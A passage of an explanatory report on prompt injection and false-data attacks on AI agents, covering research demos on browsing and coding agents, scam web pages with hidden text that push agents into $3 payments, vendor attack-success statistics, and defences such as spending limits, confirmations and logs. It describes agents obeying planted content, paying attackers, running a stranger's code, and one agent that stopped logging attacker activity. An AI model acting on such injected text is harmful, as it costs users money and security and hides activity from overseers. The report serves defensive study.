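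They divide what the model reads into three parts. I is the instructions from the developer and the user. T is data that the attacker can't write, such as the name of an email's sender, and U is data that he can write, such as the body of the email. The attacker adds his text A to U. An ordinary injected instruction works if the model behaves roughly as though A were one of its instructions:

model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I + A, T, U)

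Agent data injection works if the model behaves as though A were trusted data:

model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I, T + A, U)

The instructions don't change in the second case, so a relevance check has nothing to flag. The agent is still working on the user's task, and its actions would make sense if the data were genuine.

Choi and colleagues demonstrated this on real products. In one attack, a user asks a browsing agent to summarise a product's reviews. A planted review makes the agent click "Buy Now" when it was trying to click "Read More". The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser. It failed on ChatGPT Atlas, which labels the parts of a page with random identifiers that an attacker can't predict.

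The other two attacks worked on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one, a developer, as a precaution, asks for only the fix that a project's maintainer recommended. The agent mistakes a stranger's comment for the maintainer's and runs the stranger's command. In the other, the agent adds a stranger's malicious code to a project because it wrongly believes it has already reviewed the code.

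To measure how often models make such mistakes, the researchers gave six models 157 short test cases with simple questions, such as who wrote the first comment. On structured records such as emails and calendar entries, the models gave the attacker's answer in 31.3% to 43.3% of attacked cases. On web pages, the rate ranged from 33.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini.

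They then tested a complete agent running GPT-5.2 on a modified version of AgentDojo. Without any added defence, 935 ordinary injected instructions succeeded only 0.2% of the time, but 108 data injections succeeded 49.1% of the time. Some defences reduced the second figure:

| Defence | Data injection success | Clean utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random tags on the labels in the data | 28.7% | 83.3% |
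| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strictest version | 0.0% | 36.5% |

Meta's AlignmentCheck, the relevance check in this test, allowed 94 of the 108 attacks. That number overstates its misses, because about half the attacks failed even without a defence. But AlignmentCheck only reduced the number of successful attacks from 53 to 49 (45.4%). A defence that plans the agent's steps in advance did only slightly better, with 40.7% of attacks succeeding, because an attack that uses false data can succeed without changing the plan.

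Some of these attacks only made the agent's answer wrong, for instance by adding a false transaction to a list that the user wanted totalled, so the 49.1% is not a rate of theft. The researchers also don't report tailoring the 108 attacks to each defence, so an adaptive attacker might succeed more often. Still, the gap between 0.2% and 49.1% on the same model shows that resistance to injected instructions is a poor predictor of resistance to false data.

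Choi told The Hacker News in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack but hadn't told his team about any fix. At the time, nobody had publicly reported a criminal using it.

### Payment traps on live websites

Criminals are already writing web pages for agents to read, though. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) describes a site that scammers disguised as the documentation for a software library. In text partly hidden from human visitors, they claim that a certain error comes from a missing licence key that costs $3, and they present buying it as a routine step in getting the code to work.

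This is a false condition like the one on the disguised bill, and it could get past a relevance check in the same way. A check for the user's authorisation should stop it, since he asked for working code and never mentioned spending money.

Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and ran it with 26 language models in a sandbox with no real money at risk. Four of the models paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

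The test made payment easier than it might be in a real product. Zscaler set no spending limit and told the agent to decide which tools to use. The company lists the models that paid but gives no success rate over repeated runs, so 4 in 26 is only a rough indication. Zscaler also sells security software that it says detects these pages, which gives it a commercial interest in the threat. It found no case of the scam working on anyone's agent outside the test. The scammers' cryptocurrency account had received payments, but for larger amounts, and Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier attacks.

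A second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its hidden text told agents to rank it as the official DeBank site. When Zscaler supplied the genuine site for comparison, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. Without the genuine site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another.

Hackread's *Hackers Use Hidden Website Instructions in New Attacks on AI Assistants* mentions other such pages, including one written to make agents send $5,000 through PayPal and others meant to direct users to addresses the attackers chose.

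### Success rates that developers report

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on how often attacks succeed against its models. The table includes tests by the security firm Gray Swan and tests of agents that write code or operate a computer through its screen. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat reported those for Opus 4.6 and, in a later article, the coding results for Opus 4.8. The remaining figures come from Anthropic's Opus 5 documentation, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

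| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10, 63% in 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen control, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen control, with safeguards | — | 57.1% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker, no added safeguards | 7.03% | — |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker, with safeguards | 2.09% | — |
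| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | — | 20.0% in 15 |

The last three rows suggest that newer Claude models are harder to hijack, and that Opus 5 resists these attacks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the same model's results can vary widely between tests. A single attempt against Opus 4.8 was about 14 times as likely to succeed in the coding test as on the Gray Swan benchmark. Opus 4.6, which did badly at screen control, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment.

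The headline of VentureBeat's later article puts the success rate of attacks on browsing agents at 31% before safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 then failed in all 129 browser scenarios. That is a big improvement, but it doesn't prove the true rate is zero. If attacks had an independent 2% chance of success in each scenario, they would still fail in all 129 about 7% of the time.

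More results came out in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test reported there, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an improvement in the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5.

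OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% against indirect injection and 99.99% against direct attacks on the model's instructions, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). The first score implies a failure rate of 2.87%, but it can't be compared with Anthropic's results without knowing how many attempts each attacker had. For Google, the clearest number comes from a rival's test. The Decoder reports that attack success rates in that test reached 92% against models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, compared with 63% against Opus 4.5.

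The developers choose what to publish about their own models, and they have a commercial reason to report failed attacks. PromptArmor, a security company that tests these models from outside, has a commercial reason to find successful ones. It claims in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks have succeeded on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

### How small rates add up

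PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes the 1% attack success rate that Anthropic measured against an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them at that rate would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, as calculated earlier.

A benchmark's 1% usually can't go straight into this calculation, because it is an average over many cases, and some cases are easier to attack than others. Three invented benchmarks, all with an average of 1%, show how much this matters:

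| Chance of success per attempt | Average | Cases broken within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% in every case | 1% | 63% |
| 2% in half the cases, 0% in the rest | 1% | 43% |
| 100% in one case out of 100, 0% in the rest | 1% | 1% |

If an attacker learns nothing between attempts, an average success rate of 1% per attempt can produce at most a 63% success rate within 100 attempts. The published results also fall below the limits for their single-attempt rates. From a single-attempt rate of 4.7%, the formula for independent attempts predicts that attackers would break Opus 4.5 in 38% of cases within 10 attempts and 99% within 100. The reported rates were 33.6% and 63%, and the second matches the limit for a 1% rate only by coincidence. For Opus 5, the formula predicts 3.0% within 15 attempts, and the reported rate was 2.0%. Some cases seem to resist nearly everything the attacker tries,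 while others fail within a few attempts.

Attack tools also tend to produce similar injections repeatedly. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They retrained a small model separately on the successful injections from each of two attack tools. The model trained on 7,132 injections from one tool was easier to hijack than the model trained on 4,282 from the other. The most effective unfamiliar attack succeeded in 19 of 40 difficult cases against the first model and in 11 against the second. The same pattern appeared in three of the four setups.

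The researchers suspect that many of the 7,132 injections were rewordings of a few tricks. If so, a developer who reports that an agent resisted thousands of attacks may have tested it against only a few ideas.

An attacker who learns from failure can do better than the formula predicts, because his later attempts are stronger than his first. The same researchers trained agents to check each action against the user's request, much as RETA does. Ready-made injections succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. When attackers could rewrite their injections over about 250 tries, they succeeded in up to 10% of 40 difficult cases. The choice of difficult cases explains part of the gap.

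The risk to an ordinary user can also be lower or higher than a benchmark's attack success rate. Most bills contain no injection, so the risk from a randomly chosen bill is much lower. But an attacker targeting a particular victim can choose the task and the place where the agent is weakest.

For a public web page, the expected number of victims may be a better measure than the chance of at least one success. If n agents read the page and the average success rate is q, the expected number is

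n × q

With 10,000 agents and a 1% success rate, the attacker can expect 100 successes from a page that he wrote once, even if the attempts aren't independent. If each of those 100 agents pays him $3, he makes $300.

### Permissions, spending limits and reversible actions

The user's loss from a successful attack depends mainly on what the agent can do. If attacks succeed 1% of the time and the agent can spend at most $5, the expected loss is at most 5 cents per attempt. If the agent can spend $5,000, that limit rises to $50. Operators can nearly always reduce the amount at stake, even if they can't lower the success rate.

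The simplest way to reduce the remaining risk is to leave out tools that the task doesn't need. An agent that summarises reviews doesn't need a stored payment card, and without one, clicking "Buy Now" by mistake is unlikely to cost anything. But many people give agents wide access. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* cites a survey by the security company Menlo in which 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 20% to financial accounts.

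Adding tools to an agent adds risk. Ox Security, another vendor, examined suspicious software components, including MCP servers, which supply agents with tools. It found injected instructions or tampered tool descriptions in 22% of the MCP servers it had flagged, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. The share among all MCP servers must be lower. Ox Security's research lead, Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, pointed out that the agent already has the permissions an attacker needs.

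Spending limits help prevent large thefts but may not stop small ones. Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that the scammers his company studied may have set prices of $1 to $5 to stay below agents' usual limits. If he is right, a limit protects each user from a serious loss, but the scam as a whole still makes money.

The risk also depends on whether someone can undo the action. The fake documentation page accepted cards and cryptocurrency. A user can often dispute a card payment, but a cryptocurrency transfer is usually final. An agent can save an email as a draft or schedule a payment for the next day, which leaves time to notice a mistake. This works only if the user has a reason to look again, because a delayed payment to the wrong account will still go through if nobody checks the account number.

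Evidence for these limits is mostly expert judgement. In a review of recent incidents summarised by SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*, security specialists recommended network isolation, narrowly scoped credentials and monitoring. Many of those incidents involved agents exceeding their limits or malicious software spreading between systems, so they don't show how much these precautions reduce damage from injections.

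In Choi and colleagues' tests, Progent's rules on permitted calls cut successful data injections by more than half, from 53 to 24, and lowered utility on tasks without an attack by only about five points. Most of the benefit came from cases where a rule restricted the value that the attacker had changed.

### Asking the user to confirm

Many agents ask for approval before they do something risky, but Choi and colleagues' attacks worked on products that had this safeguard. Claude in Chrome asked the user before clicking, but its message didn't identify the button or explain why the agent wanted to click it. A user who had asked for a summary of reviews couldn't tell a click on "Read More" from one on "Buy Now".

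The coding agents gave more information, but much of it was wrong. Before running the stranger's command, they described it in their displayed reasoning as the maintainer's fix. The developer had asked for the maintainer's fix, so he would probably approve the command. Choi and colleagues point out that he could catch the attack by checking the original discussion or code himself, but then he would be doing the work he had given to the agent.

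This is good evidence that the messages left out what a user would need to know, but weaker evidence about how people behave. The researchers themselves judged the messages, and they report no experiment in which users had to approve or reject them.

A second model that warns the user may not fix this. AlignmentCheck flagged 14 of the 108 data injection cases for human review, but in 13 of those 14 its explanation was unrelated to the false data. A user who investigated the stated problem and found nothing wrong might approve the action with more confidence.

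Confirmation can help because the user may know things that the agent doesn't. He knows whether he wanted to buy the product and may recognise his landlord's account number. In Shi and colleagues' test of Progent, human review eliminated the remaining successful attacks, although they assumed that the reviewer would recognise a malicious address. Similarly, in Zscaler's second experiment, where the reviewers were models, none accepted the fake site when they also had the real one.

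A useful confirmation should therefore give the user something to compare. For the bill, it could show the exact payment details, along with the fact that the account number came from the file and that last month's payment to the same payee went to a different account. The user could then see what had changed without opening the doctored file.

The software that runs the tools should produce this message, because the agent's account may repeat the attacker's claims. In the attack with the maintainer's fix, the software's record still contained the stranger's real username, although the model had misread it. A confirmation built from that record would have shown the developer who had suggested the command.

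Even a good message takes effort to read. If one payment in 1,000 is malicious, a careful user has to read and approve 999 genuine ones for each theft he prevents, and he may stop reading long before then. Asking only about new payees, large amounts and irreversible actions would reduce the number of questions, but it would also let through small payments like the $3 licence key, unless every new payee triggers a question.

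Warning the user is much less useful after the agent has acted. Researchers at Salt Labs got the agent Manus to run code from an email, and according to TechRadar, Manus warned the owner only after the code had run. Manus has since fixed the flaw.

### What logs can catch

A log can't prevent the first theft, but it can help an operator find out what happened and block the same attack on other agents. To do that, it needs to record where each value came from as well as what the agent did. If the entry for a payment includes the account number and the document it came from, the operator can search for other payments that used the same document.

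The agent shouldn't be able to change the log or decide what goes into it. In Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, Adrien Merveille of the security company Check Point describes a business that used agents to search its security logs for signs of attack. Attackers planted an instruction in the data the agents read, and an agent stopped recording the attackers' activity. This is a vendor's anecdote with few details, but it fits Choi and colleagues' finding that an agent can wrongly treat code as already reviewed. If the agent writes its own log, the log may contain the same mistake.

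Someone also has to read the log. If nobody does, the user may not learn of the changed account number until the real payee writes to ask why the bill is still unpaid.
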